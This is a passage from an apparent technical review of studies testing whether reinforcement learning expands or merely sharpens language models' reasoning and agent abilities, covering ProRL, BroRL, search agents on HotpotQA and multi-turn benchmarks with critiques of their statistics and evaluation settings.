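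The first version took eight runs. In the first, validation scores began to fall, and a reset restored progress. Later the model began repeating its answers without stopping, so the team penalised responses that did not end properly. The team then raised the attempts per problem from 16 to 32 for two further runs, with a reset in each, and doubled the maximum response length in the last run. Final accuracy exceeded the base model's by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

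Those gains were measured at one attempt, so they could all come from sharpening. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL reports new reasoning patterns after training, but also some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k.

The most thorough check comes from Wu and colleagues, whose team includes four of ProRL's developers. They compared both versions of ProRL with the base model on 3,404 questions. Each model got 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question, between 1,024 and 16,384 at each Reasoning Gym puzzle, and 1,024 or 2,048 at anything else. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved.

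Several puzzle types show real expansion by this measure. The first version of ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts on three of them:

- arc_1d, which asks for the rule that transforms one row of numbers into another
- boxnet, which asks for a plan to move boxes to their targets
- a version of graph colouring with 20 points, which asks for colours such that no two connected points match

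On other tasks, training had made the model worse at large k. In leg_counting, which asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals, ProRL solved 28% of questions with one attempt and the base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%. The base model also overtook ProRL as attempts increased on puzzles about family relationships and on raising numbers to powers. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts, the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems and ProRL solved 25.

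On a third group of puzzles, training raised accuracy without letting the model solve new questions, though the accuracy gain alone could have suggested that it did. On a hard version of graph colouring, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time and the base model 12%, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

Newly solved questions made up 3.6% of the second version's successes outside mathematics, compared with 0.7% within it. ProRL's defenders can cite this difference, which one would expect if reinforcement learning adds more where pretraining covered less. But the model also failed to solve about 10% of the non-mathematical questions that the base model had solved, compared with 4% in mathematics.

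Wu and colleagues ran the same comparison on other RLVR-trained models. The last column of the table reports a sign test, which treats the questions as independent, although results on puzzles of the same type are probably correlated.

| Trained model | Questions gained | Questions lost | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 (1.5B) | 36 | 163 | under 1 in a million |
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5B) | 48 | 175 | under 1 in a million |
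| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | 26 | 86 | under 1 in a million |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7B) | 28 | 56 | 0.3% |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B) | 8 | 23 | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 16 | 23 | 34% |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 83 | 104 | 14% |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but for the last two the difference could easily be due to chance. OLMo-2 gained many more questions than the others. Wu and colleagues tested it at only 256 attempts and only on mathematics, so more of its gains may be questions the base model would have solved with more attempts.

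They also measured, for individual questions, the probability each model assigned to solutions written by stronger models. On olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions fell from 1.41 under the base model to 1.28 under ProRL, meaning ProRL assigned them a higher probability. On problems that only the base model solved, perplexity rose. The gains and losses therefore coincided with changes in the probability of good solutions, which would not be expected if sampling luck alone explained them.

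### More attempts per problem

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training ProRL's 3,000-step model, which had stopped improving. They first used the same method, with 16 attempts per problem. After 535 more steps, the mathematics score had risen from 61.7 to 62.0, code from 52.0 to 52.7, and puzzles from 61.3 to 61.5. The puzzle score had been higher at an intermediate checkpoint.

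Liu and colleagues then increased the number of attempts per problem to 512. The scores reached 62.9, 53.5 and 62.8 in slightly less time than the 535 steps had taken, and they were still rising when the run ended. On some benchmarks, neither method produced consistent gains, and the researchers suggest that even 512 attempts may be too few for the hardest problems.

A larger group of attempts is more likely to include a rare success. For a problem that the model solves one time in a thousand, the chance of at least one success rises from 1.6% with 16 attempts to 40% with 512. The share of samples usable for training rose from 41% to 62%.

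Liu and colleagues give another reason, which concerns correct answers that the model happens not to sample. They analyse a simplified case in which a response is a single token and some tokens are correct. An update raises the probability of the correct tokens it sampled and lowers that of the wrong ones, and both changes increase the total probability of being correct. Tokens that nobody sampled also shift, because probabilities have to add up to 1. When most of the sampled tokens earned a reward, the unsampled ones lose probability, including the correct ones. For a token with probability p, the expected size of this side effect after N samples is proportional to

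p²(1 − p)^N

which shrinks as N grows. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, small groups sometimes made correct tokens less likely, and very large groups made all of them more likely.

This is a plausible account of how training loses rare solutions, but the simulation leaves out the shared weights through which learning on one problem affects another. The real model's accuracy improved only slightly. On more than 10,000 questions, with equal compute, larger groups had an advantage of a third of a percentage point, which is too small to settle whether the model can now solve problems it previously could not.

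Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller version of the same change, from 8 attempts per problem to 32. Pass@128 improved, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They stopped that run after 220 steps because of its cost.

### Overtraining as a cause of the losses

Chen and colleagues argue that standard training can be expected to lower pass@256, whether or not the model is also learning to solve new problems. They start from the eight attempts that a typical run makes at each problem. If one of them succeeds, the best estimate of the success rate is 1/8. At that rate, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about 1 in 10^15, so pass@256 for that problem is effectively at its maximum already.

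Training keeps updating the model on problems where at least one attempt succeeded. Each update makes the successful attempts more likely, which makes the model's output less varied. This can improve accuracy, but it cannot improve pass@256 on that problem, and it may make the model lose rare solutions to other problems. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. Most updates are overtraining by this standard, because most involve a problem with at least one success.

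Their run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits the description. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the model solved on at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%. The run by Yue and colleagues also gained most of its accuracy early and lost most of its coverage late.

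The average therefore doesn't show that, by the end of the run, the model had gained 38 problems and lost 152. Chen and colleagues are right that the average alone does not rule out the model having learned to solve new problems. Their evidence that the 38 gains are new abilities is weaker, because the model solved 21 of those problems only once in 256 attempts.

To separate the two movements, they also trained versions of the model that each updated only on problems with a particular number of successes out of eight attempts. The version that used only problems with no successes ended above the base model at pass@256 on both of the harder benchmarks. Versions that used problems with more successes tended to do worse.

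This experiment would have been impossible with GRPO, because a group with no successes gives no learning signal. Chen and colleagues used rewards of +1 and −1 without comparing attempts within the group, so eight failures still make those eight wrong answers less likely. Other answers then become more likely, and these may include correct ones that the model has not yet tried.

The result looks like expansion, but it could also be sharpening of very rare successes. If the model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, eight attempts will all fail 96% of the time, so the problem will nearly always count as unsolved in training. Raising the success rate to 5% increases pass@256 from 72% to almost 100%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their zero-success problems are of this kind.

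They turned the idea into a training method that gives the most weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts, some weight to those with one to three, and none to the rest. The table compares its pass@256 with those of the base model and REINFORCE, a standard method.

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Weighted toward unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
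| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The new method prevents the losses almost completely, but it is up to about two and a half points less accurate than the most accurate alternative. The only clear gain over the base model is on AIME 2025, where it amounts to three problems out of 30. The experiment is good evidence that the losses come from how people train these models and are not inherent to reinforcement learning, but it is much weaker evidence that the training expands what a model can solve.

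The argument also has a gap, because training on a problem the model can already solve may help it solve a different one. Any real gains among the 70 test problems the model gained in its first two passes through the data came from practice on other problems.

### Help from a teacher

The largest gains in pass@256 come from Cai and colleagues, whose method has three stages, repeated three times. They first sample each training problem up to 256 times to measure how hard it is for the current model. Then they select 20 to 43 problems near the limit of the model's ability, some that it solved only after dozens of attempts and some that it never solved, and fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions to them. Finally, they run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems matched to the model's level.

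Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the training raised the average pass@256 of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by 9.8 points over their base models, while ordinary RLVR on its own lowered it by half a point. The base models had failed 538 test problems in 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. That left 312 unsolved, but the trained models failed 350 in total, so they must have failed 38 that the base models had solved, and luck cannot explain so large a difference between gains and losses.

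For three of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the pass@256 in the paper's summary is ten points higher than in its full results. For example, the trained Llama 3.1 model scores 60.0% on AIME 2024 in the summary but 50.0% in the full results, while its base model scored 53.3%. If the lower figures are right, the average gain is about 7.8 points.

Some of the base models also score suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and only 16.7% of them in 256, yet Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge solutions to AIME problems. Its low score is more likely due to something in the test, such as a limit on response length or a strict answer format, than to a lack of mathematical ability. If so, training could have raised the score by teaching the model to finish its answers. That might also be why ordinary RLVR, without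 any teacher, raised the pass@256 of another model, Qwen3-8B, by 24 points on AIME 2025.

Even if the gains are real, they do not show that reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities by itself. The teacher's solutions contain information that the base model may not have had. There are only 60 to 103 of them per model over all three rounds, and they are for training problems, not test problems, so the model did have to generalise. But Cai and colleagues compare their method only with the base model and with RLVR without a teacher. A comparison with a base model trained on the teacher's solutions, without reinforcement learning, would show how much the reinforcement learning added.

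### What Yue and colleagues expected from interaction

Yue and colleagues do not think that reinforcement learning is limited in principle. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero used it to discover strategies nobody had taught them. But they point out that a language model chooses among vastly more possible sequences than a Go program does, and that it starts from pretraining instead of from scratch.

They argue that pretraining both enables and limits reinforcement learning. Without it, a model would almost never produce a correct solution, so there would be no reward to learn from. But a pretrained model mostly samples the kinds of solution it learned in pretraining. Attempts that differ greatly from these are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the model back toward the kinds it learned before.

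They suggest better exploration methods, larger-scale training and interaction over many turns. An agent that acts, sees the result and tries something else could learn from experiences that its pretraining did not supply, whereas a model that submits a single answer cannot revise it. They ran no multi-turn experiments to test this conjecture.

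## A search agent on two-step questions

Zhai and colleagues tested the conjecture about interaction in April 2026, using an agent that answers questions by searching a small collection of Wikipedia paragraphs. They concluded that reinforcement learning enlarges the set of questions such an agent can answer when one search depends on the result of another. Given 64 attempts per question, their trained agent answered 81 of 100 two-step questions at least once, and the base model answered 77. A difference of four questions is weak evidence for a general conclusion, but the paper still matters because it introduced a measure that later work has adopted and compared reinforcement learning with SFT on the same training questions.

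### Attempts and turns as separate budgets

An agent can use extra computation in two ways. It can start the task again, or it can take more turns within one attempt. Pass@k covers only the restarts, so Zhai and colleagues added the interaction budget T. They run n attempts with a limit of T searches each, count the successes c_T, and apply the usual estimator:

Pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c_T, k) / C(n, k)

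Here, T is the number of searches, not counting the final answer. When T = 0, the agent has to answer from memory, and the measure is the same as ordinary pass@k.

Suppose the agent is asked for the nationality of the director of Film X and has never heard of the film. Each search finds the right paragraph 60% of the time. With two searches per attempt, the agent finds the director and then the nationality on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of attempts, so Pass@(1,2) is 36%. With one search per attempt, it may learn the director's name, but the next attempt starts without it. The agent therefore never reaches the paragraph with the answer, even in 64 attempts, which use 32 times as many searches as one two-search attempt.

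They may still produce the answer by luck. If the agent guesses the right nationality 5% of the time, Pass@(64,1) is 96%. The score therefore shows the need for a second search only when the answer is hard to guess and the second paragraph is hard to find without the first.

Zhai and colleagues say that a trained model has expanded its capability if it solves at least one task that the base model does not solve at the same T. They prove that the trained model's set of solved tasks is then larger than its overlap with the base model's set, which follows directly from the definition. The definition ignores losses, so a model that gains one task and loses ten still counts as expanded. A second batch of attempts from the base model would often meet the definition too.

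### The design

The questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset that Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built by showing crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asking for questions that needed both. A "bridge" question depends on an entity it doesn't name. To find out when the singer of Radiohead was born, for example, a reader must first learn that the singer is Thom Yorke. A "comparison" question names both subjects, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?", so the two searches can happen in either order.

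Zhai and colleagues tested the agent on 100 bridge questions and 100 comparison questions from HotpotQA, and on 100 mathematics problems for which it had no tool. Each HotpotQA question came with ten paragraphs, the two that the question's writer saw and eight distractors on similar subjects. The agent's only tool returned the paragraph that best matched the words of its query.

The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through its developer's instruction tuning. Zhai and colleagues trained it in two ways on the same 200 HotpotQA questions:

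- For reinforcement learning, they ran GRPO for ten passes through the questions, with eight attempts per question and a reward of 1 for an answer that exactly matched the reference. This took about 55 hours on one GPU.
- For SFT, they wrote one example trajectory per question from a template. The template searched for the titles of the two correct paragraphs and then gave the reference answer. Three passes took about 12 minutes.

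They then gave each model 64 attempts at every question, with limits of zero, one, two, three and five searches, at a temperature of 0.7.

### The results

On the bridge questions with up to five searches, the base model was slightly more accurate than the model trained with reinforcement learning. Their ranking reversed at about four attempts.

| Attempts per bridge question | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
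|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 54.1% | 48.9% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 69.0% | 64.1% |
| 64 | 77% | 81% | 73% |

This is the reverse of the single-turn crossover that Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues describe their agent as somewhat less reliable but able to solve additional problems. The counts below are for individual questions after 64 attempts, again with up to five searches where the agent had a tool.

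| Questions | Reinforcement learning, gained / lost | SFT, gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| Comparison | 5 / 1 | 5 / 2 |
| Bridge | 5 / 1 | 3 / 7 |

The mathematics problems were a negative control, a test where the researchers expected reinforcement learning to have no effect. The base model and the trained one both solved 84 of 100. Zhai and colleagues present this as a replication of the single-turn result, but it is weaker than that because their model had trained only on searching, while Yue and colleagues tested models that had trained on mathematics. Nobody would expect search practice to add mathematical ability, whether or not training on mathematics can. A closer single-turn control would train the model on the same HotpotQA questions with all ten paragraphs in the prompt and no searching.

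### Whether five against one is enough

If two models are equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one occurs about 22% of the time under the sign test, so the bridge result alone does not show that the trained agent can solve more questions than the base model.

In the mathematics control, SFT on search trajectories gained five problems and lost none, a larger net change than reinforcement learning produced on the bridge questions. Zhai and colleagues see no systematic order in mathematics differences of up to five points. By that standard, four points on the bridge questions should not count for much either.

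The 81 solved questions come from the end of training, at step 1,000. At step 850 the model solved 78, one more than the base model. The average training reward showed no upward trend over those last 150 steps, so much of the final lead may be fluctuation between checkpoints. A second training run, with a bonus for retrieving unusual sets of paragraphs, stopped early at step 700. It also reached 78, solving four questions the base model missed and missing three the base model solved.

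Zhai and colleagues use a bootstrap to argue that their result isn't noise. For each question, they redraw 64 attempts using the observed success rate and recount the gains and losses. A question with no successes has an observed rate of zero, so it stays unsolved in every redraw, and the method can't detect when the base model missed a question through bad luck. Even so, reinforcement learning gains an average of 5.0 bridge questions and loses 2.7 across the redraws, which cuts the net gain from four to 2.3. The trained model's average total is 77.2, with a 95% interval from 74 to 80, which excludes the reported 81. The total falls because a question solved once in 64 attempts drops out of about 36% of redraws. For nearly four questions to drop out on average, at least ten of the 81 must have had very few successes.

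Zhai and colleagues sampled separately at each of five search limits, and the trained model solved more bridge questions than the base model at every limit. This makes a lucky batch of attempts a less likely explanation, although all five comparisons share one training run and the same 100 questions. Bridge and comparison questions together show ten gains and two losses, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the training helped the agent answer a few more search questions. It does not support the abstract's narrower claim that the expansion is specific to sequential searching, because comparison questions also showed five gains and one loss.

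### One search is often enough

The base model solved 67 of the 100 bridge questions with one search per attempt, and 76 with two. By the argument from Film X, an agent limited to one search should have failed most of them however often it tried.

The questions are a large part of the reason. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) examined 100 bridge questions from the same part of HotpotQA, in the same ten-paragraph format. They judged that only 27% required a reader to combine two paragraphs. In 35%, the irrelevant paragraphs were too easy to rule out. For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the reader does not need to look up the reserve. Another 26% contained redundant clues, and 8% needed only one paragraph to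 begin with. In a separate test, people who saw only one of the two relevant paragraphs scored 82 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, and people who saw both scored 87.

Those readers were given all the remaining paragraphs, whereas the agent has to retrieve the right one. But it has only ten to choose from, and 64 attempts give it many chances to find a query that retrieves the answer directly. More attempts can therefore make up for fewer searches on many of these questions, which the two-budget measure was supposed to rule out.

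The results at 64 attempts don't fit the idea that reinforcement learning taught the agent to use one search result in the next search. If it had, we would expect the agent to lead only when it could search at least twice.

| Searches allowed | Base model, bridge questions solved | After reinforcement learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 | +4 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | +4 |
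| 3 | 76 | 78 | +2 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 | +4 |

The trained model's lead is as large with one search as with five, and larger with none. Going from one search to two lets each model answer nine more questions correctly. The overall lead therefore isn't evidence that training improved sequential searching. The table doesn't prove that training had no effect on sequential searching, though, because the questions behind the lead may differ from row to row.

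A better test would use only questions that nobody can answer from a single paragraph. Min and colleagues estimate that roughly a quarter of the bridge questions are of this kind, or about 27 of the 100. With so few questions, a difference of a few correct answers would again be hard to tell from luck.

### When extra searches lower the score

Zhai and colleagues prove that Pass@(k,T) cannot fall as T increases, but it falls in their results. On comparison questions, the base model's accuracy is 31.6% with up to two searches, 20.1% with up to three and 18.6% with up to five. Each figure comes from 6,400 attempts, so sampling noise would account for less than two points.

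The proof starts from a fixed set of attempts. An attempt that reaches a correct answer after two searches also fits within a limit of five, so raising the limit can add successes but never remove any. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way under every limit. In the experiment, however, each limit had its own set of attempts, and the limit evidently changed what the agent did.

The agent's success at T = 2 does not carry over to T = 5, most likely because the lower limit forces it to answer sooner. With T = 0 the agent has to answer without searching, and the program presumably demands an answer at the other limits too. At T = 2, an agent that would have kept searching has to answer after its second paragraph, and it is often right. At T = 5, the same agent searches again and may lose track of the question or never commit to an answer.

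The system prompt that Zhai and colleagues print does not mention a search limit, so their agent could not have planned around one. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the prompt gives the total number of turns and how many remain. The agent's behaviour can then depend on T from the first action, which is another reason the proof fails. An evaluator who wants the guarantee can run every attempt once under the largest limit, record the turn at which it succeeds, and count the successes up to each T. However, this scores an agent at T = 2 on a plan it made for five turns.

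Training nearly removed this failure, which affects the comparison between models. When the search limit rose from two to five, accuracy on comparison questions fell by 13 points for the base model but by only two points after reinforcement learning and one after SFT, because the trained agents had learned when to stop searching. On these questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning leads the base model by nine points with a limit of five searches, but trails it, 29.9% to 31.6%, with a limit of two.

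Averaged over both kinds of search question, the base model gets 32.9% right with a limit of two searches. The model trained with reinforcement learning gets 31.3% with the same limit and 30.7% with five. Limiting the base model to two searches therefore gives slightly better accuracy than training it for 55 hours. At 64 attempts, the gain on comparison questions also shrinks when each model uses its best search limit. The base model solves 84 with one search, and the trained model solves 86 with five.

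### The comparison with SFT

The paper's clearest difference is between its two trained models. Of the ten bridge questions that only one of them solved, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine and the SFT model solved one. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The paper also claims that SFT reduced the range of questions the base model could solve, but the evidence for this is weaker. The SFT model solved three questions that the base model did not, and failed seven that the base model solved. A split like that would occur about a third of the time between equally good models.

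Zhai and colleagues conclude that self-directed exploration caused the difference, since both models trained on the same questions. But their training had little else in common. The SFT model trained on 200 trajectories, one per question, all written from two short templates. GRPO used 16,000 trajectories that the model generated in its own words, and it learned from failures as well as successes. Any of these differences could have made SFT worse.

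The templates were also written by someone who, unlike the agent, knew the titles of both correct paragraphs, so every search went directly to the right page. An agent trained on them never sees a search fail and gets no practice in trying a different query. To isolate the effect of exploration, the researchers could have fine-tuned the base model on its own successful attempts at the 200 questions, which would have removed the templates while keeping the imitation objective.

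The result still gives developers a reason to prefer this version of reinforcement learning to this version of SFT for two-step questions. But it is not evidence about SFT on varied trajectories from a strong agent, which many developers use to prepare a model before reinforcement learning.

### Three attempts to find what changed

Zhai and colleagues then tried to determine whether the improvement came from searching or reasoning. They took 200 successful bridge trajectories from the trained agent and measured the base model's perplexity on each part, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. The perplexity was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the thoughts and answers. They inferred that the agent had mostly learned a new way of reasoning about what it retrieved.

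The inference needs a comparison with the base model's own trajectories, which the paper does not include. Queries largely repeat names from the question or from the last paragraph, so they should be easier for any model to predict than free-form thoughts. The SFT model's trajectories support this explanation. Their perplexity was 2.73 for queries and 3.93 for reasoning, again a ratio between 1.4 and 1.5, despite completely different training. The gap probably reflects the two kinds of text more than anything the model learned through reinforcement learning.

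The second test counted the different sequences of queries that each model produced in 64 attempts at a bridge question. The base model averaged 40.1, the model trained with reinforcement learning 45.5 and the SFT model 14.7. SFT made the agent repeat itself more often, which fits its weak results when given many attempts. Reinforcement learning made the agent's queries slightly more varied, though it usually narrows a model's output.

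That extra variety may be a simpler explanation for the crossing curves. A more varied agent tends to be less accurate on a single attempt but to solve more questions over many attempts, as this one did. Raising the base model's temperature might have the same effect without any training. Zhai and colleagues tested only one temperature, and they list a temperature sweep among the most important next runs because they worry that training may have reduced the model's variety. Given their count of queries, the sweep matters more for checking whether the base model would catch up at a higher temperature.

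In the third test, the researchers swapped searches and their results between the two models. They took these from one model's first successful attempt at each question, removed that model's reasoning, and asked one of the two models to answer from the results alone.

| Searches from | Answer from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 10 of 77 |
| Base model | Trained model | 11 of 77 |
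| Trained model | Base model | 12 of 81 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 12 of 81 |

The rows differ by one or two questions, too few to distinguish from noise. Zhai and colleagues read the difference as a slight shift toward better search plans, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion from perplexity that the improvement was in the reasoning. The low scores are another reason for caution. Every set of search results came from an attempt that had reached the right answer, yet both models failed on more than 85% of them. The new prompt removed the earlier reasoning and asked for a short answer straight away, so the test measured something quite different from the agent's normal work.

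*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) reports a more informative version of this test on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. One model starts the task, and another takes over partway through with the same history, surroundings and remaining actions. The study compared an SFT checkpoint with a reinforcement-trained one on 30 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, running each task four times. The reinforcement-trained agent got to within two actions of success about six times as often. It was also better at finishing the task when both agents started from identical copies of those situations.

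Liu and Qian's design addresses a selection problem in the swap by Zhai and colleagues, who used only questions that the model supplying the searches had solved. Liu and Qian count attempts that never get close as failures. When they dropped those attempts, their estimate of how the two skills combine changed direction, though with a wide margin of error. They measured success rates rather than what each model can do in many attempts, so their result shows where a gain comes from, but not that the SFT checkpoint could never have solved the same tasks.

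### New ability or reweighting

Zhai and colleagues say the five gained bridge questions are beyond the base agent's ability "at any sampling budget". They also conclude that reinforcement learning works by reweighting, which makes some of the base model's existing strategies more likely without adding many new ones. The two statements can't both be true of the same questions. If the base model already had a successful strategy and training made it more frequent, the base model would have succeeded with enough samples.

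The experiment shows only that the base model did not solve those questions in 64 attempts. The model could still have a success rate of a few percent on each, in which case training only made an existing ability more reliable.

Their reading of the five questions points toward sharpening. In each case the base model found the linking name with its first search, but then repeated the first question in other words, wrote too specific a second query, or picked out the wrong name. The trained agent made almost the same first search and then copied the linking name into the next one. The base model can surely copy a name from a paragraph, but it seems to have done so too rarely on these questions to succeed within 64 tries.

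A direct check would have been to run the base model 1,000 more times on each of the five questions. At the 10 to 30 attempts per second that Zhai and colleagues report, this would have taken less than ten minutes on one GPU. If the model still never succeeded, the upper bound on its success rate would fall to about 0.3% per question, and the claim of new ability would be much stronger.

Some of the gain may also come from how the agent answers. With no searches allowed, the base model solved six of the 100 comparison questions in 64 attempts at each, and reinforcement learning raised this to 24. The SFT model solved 67. Many of these questions name two possible answers, so a model that kept guessing should get most of them. The base model must usually have failed to give an answer in an acceptable form, perhaps because it was still trying to search. Exact matching adds to the problem because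 a correct answer in slightly different words gets no credit, and training on exact-match rewards teaches the expected wording. A more lenient grader would show how many of the base model's failures came from the form or wording of its answers.

### Limits and follow-up

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model with 7 billion parameters, one search tool, ten paragraphs per question and 200 training questions. They did not test more than five searches, and they had not yet run the experiment on a larger Qwen model or on Llama. They planned to add these runs, and the temperature sweep, in a revised version. They also suggest applying the measure to search agents that other groups have trained and released. That would lose the matched comparison with SFT but test better-trained agents than theirs.

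The work closest to a replication is by Zhu and colleagues, who adopted Pass@(k,T) in November 2026. They treat the expansion on two-step questions as established and did not repeat the HotpotQA experiment. They used newer Qwen models and different tasks, and gave each model up to 128 attempts.

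## Grid games, code revision, tool calls and terminal tasks

Zhu and colleagues took Zhai and colleagues' claim about search agents and tested it on a much wider range of tasks. Their trained agents solved more tasks than the base models, even when each model had 128 attempts per task. But with a quarter of the usual turns, this advantage mostly disappeared, and the base models did clearly better at revising code.

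### Five environments and three algorithms

The agents worked in five environments:

- FrozenLake, whose rules appear in Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, is a grid game in which the agent earns a reward only if it reaches a goal without stepping into a hole, here within 70 moves.
- DeepCoder-MT gives the agent a programming problem and up to ten turns to submit a program, see how it does on unit tests, and revise it.
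- BFCL, a benchmark from Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, tests whether an agent calls the right software functions, including in tasks where one call affects the next, and the limit here was 24 turns.
- InterCode-SQL, from Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, asks the agent to answer a question by querying a database, here within ten turns.
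- Terminal-Bench, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it, sets jobs such as compiling code or configuring a system inside an isolated container and checks the result with a test suite, here after at most 50 turns.

The base models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which their developer had already trained to reason and follow instructions before release. To check that the results were not specific to Qwen, Zhu and colleagues also trained InternVL3.5-8B, which accepts images, on FrozenLake and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on DeepCoder-MT. They trained and tested on different tasks. For example, no FrozenLake map appeared in both sets, and the training tasks for BFCL and Terminal-Bench came from other collections.

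The main algorithm was GRPO, with 16 attempts per task. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so Zhu and colleagues also tried two algorithms that can credit actions differently. One of them, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the outcome from each point in an attempt. It then reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces the other algorithm, GiGPO, which is designed for long tasks. It finds points where several attempts at a task reached the same situation and compares what the agent did next. For example, three FrozenLake attempts might pass through the same square. In one, the agent reaches the goal five moves later, in another it takes 20 moves, and in the third it falls into a hole. With a discount of 0.95 per move, the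 three choices made at that square have values of 0.95^5 = 0.77, 0.95^20 = 0.36 and 0. GiGPO compares these values with their average and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. The agent therefore learns which move was better at that square and learns to prefer quick solutions. The paper reports gains over GRPO of more than 12% on simulated household tasks and more than 9% on simulated shopping.

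### The curves up to 128 attempts

The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as k grew to 128. This held on all five tasks with GRPO, at both Qwen sizes, and for the two models from other families. PPO and GiGPO gave the same result on the tasks where Zhu and colleagues tried them. On single-turn tasks, by contrast, Yue and colleagues had found that the base models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts.

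So much repetition makes luck an unlikely explanation, and in that respect the evidence is much stronger than a lead of four questions on HotpotQA. However, the paper plots the curves but doesn't report how many individual tasks each model gained and lost, and a trained model could be ahead on average and still have lost some tasks. A base model that fails all 128 attempts at a task could also still succeed up to about 2% of the time, so some of the apparent expansion may be sharpening of rare successes.

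A larger concern is that the evaluation settings could bias every comparison in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.0 with no top-p cut-off, but evaluated at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. As in the single-turn experiments, settings like these can prevent a base model from making its rarer choices. If the base model had only two tokens to choose between, these settings would remove the right one even at a probability of 20%.

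The evaluation settings could matter a lot for agents that get stuck. After an error message, a base model might put most of its probability on repeating the failed command and 20% on trying something else. Under these settings, it would repeat the command every time. Training would sample the alternative often enough to reinforce it, so the trained agent would seem to have gained an ability to recover that its base model lacked. Nobody has shown that this happened here. The settings also keep a small model from producing nonsense, so they may have helped the base models on other tasks. Rerunning the base models at a temperature of 1.0 would show how much of the gap depends on the settings.

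DeepCoder-MT is also hard to compare with single-turn code because each attempt can include up to ten programs, so 128 attempts can include 1,280. Both models had the same allowance, but a model that keeps resubmitting nearly the same program benefits less from it. Part of the trained model's lead may come from making real changes between submissions, which would be a useful skill but a different one from writing programs that the base model could not write.

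### When turns run short

Zhu and colleagues then fixed k at 8 and varied the interaction budget. The table gives pass@8 for Qwen3-8B, with the base model's score first and the GRPO-trained model's second.

| Task | Quarter of the turns | Half | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 34.0 / 31.9 | 49.5 / 58.8 | 52.7 / 68.5 | 58.5 / 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 42.8 / 31.5 | 51.6 / 54.5 | 54.6 / 60.8 | 56.8 / 66.5 |
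| BFCL | 4.8 / 3.8 | 23.2 / 27.5 | 29.4 / 39.0 | 37.8 / 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL | 29.8 / 27.0 | 34.9 / 40.5 | 37.6 / 45.7 | 40.8 / 49.4 |

GRPO was ahead by 7 to 20 points with all the turns, but behind on every task with a quarter of them. The smaller model followed the same pattern, except for a tie on InterCode-SQL with a quarter of the turns.

Most of the deficits at the tightest budget are only one to three points, so it is safer to say that the advantage vanished than that it reversed. The exception is DeepCoder-MT, where the base model won by 4.5 to 14 points at a quarter of the turns, at both model sizes and against all three algorithms. At the larger size, the base model was still ahead of the GiGPO-trained model on DeepCoder-MT at half the turns and on InterCode-SQL at three quarters.

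These scores are for only eight attempts, so they are weak evidence about the capability boundary. If training raises an agent's success rate on a task from 5% to 20%, pass@8 goes from 34% to 83%, even though the base model could already solve the task. The table does show that training helps the agent make use of more turns on DeepCoder-MT, where going from a quarter of the turns to all of them adds 14 points to the base model's score and 35 to the trained model's.

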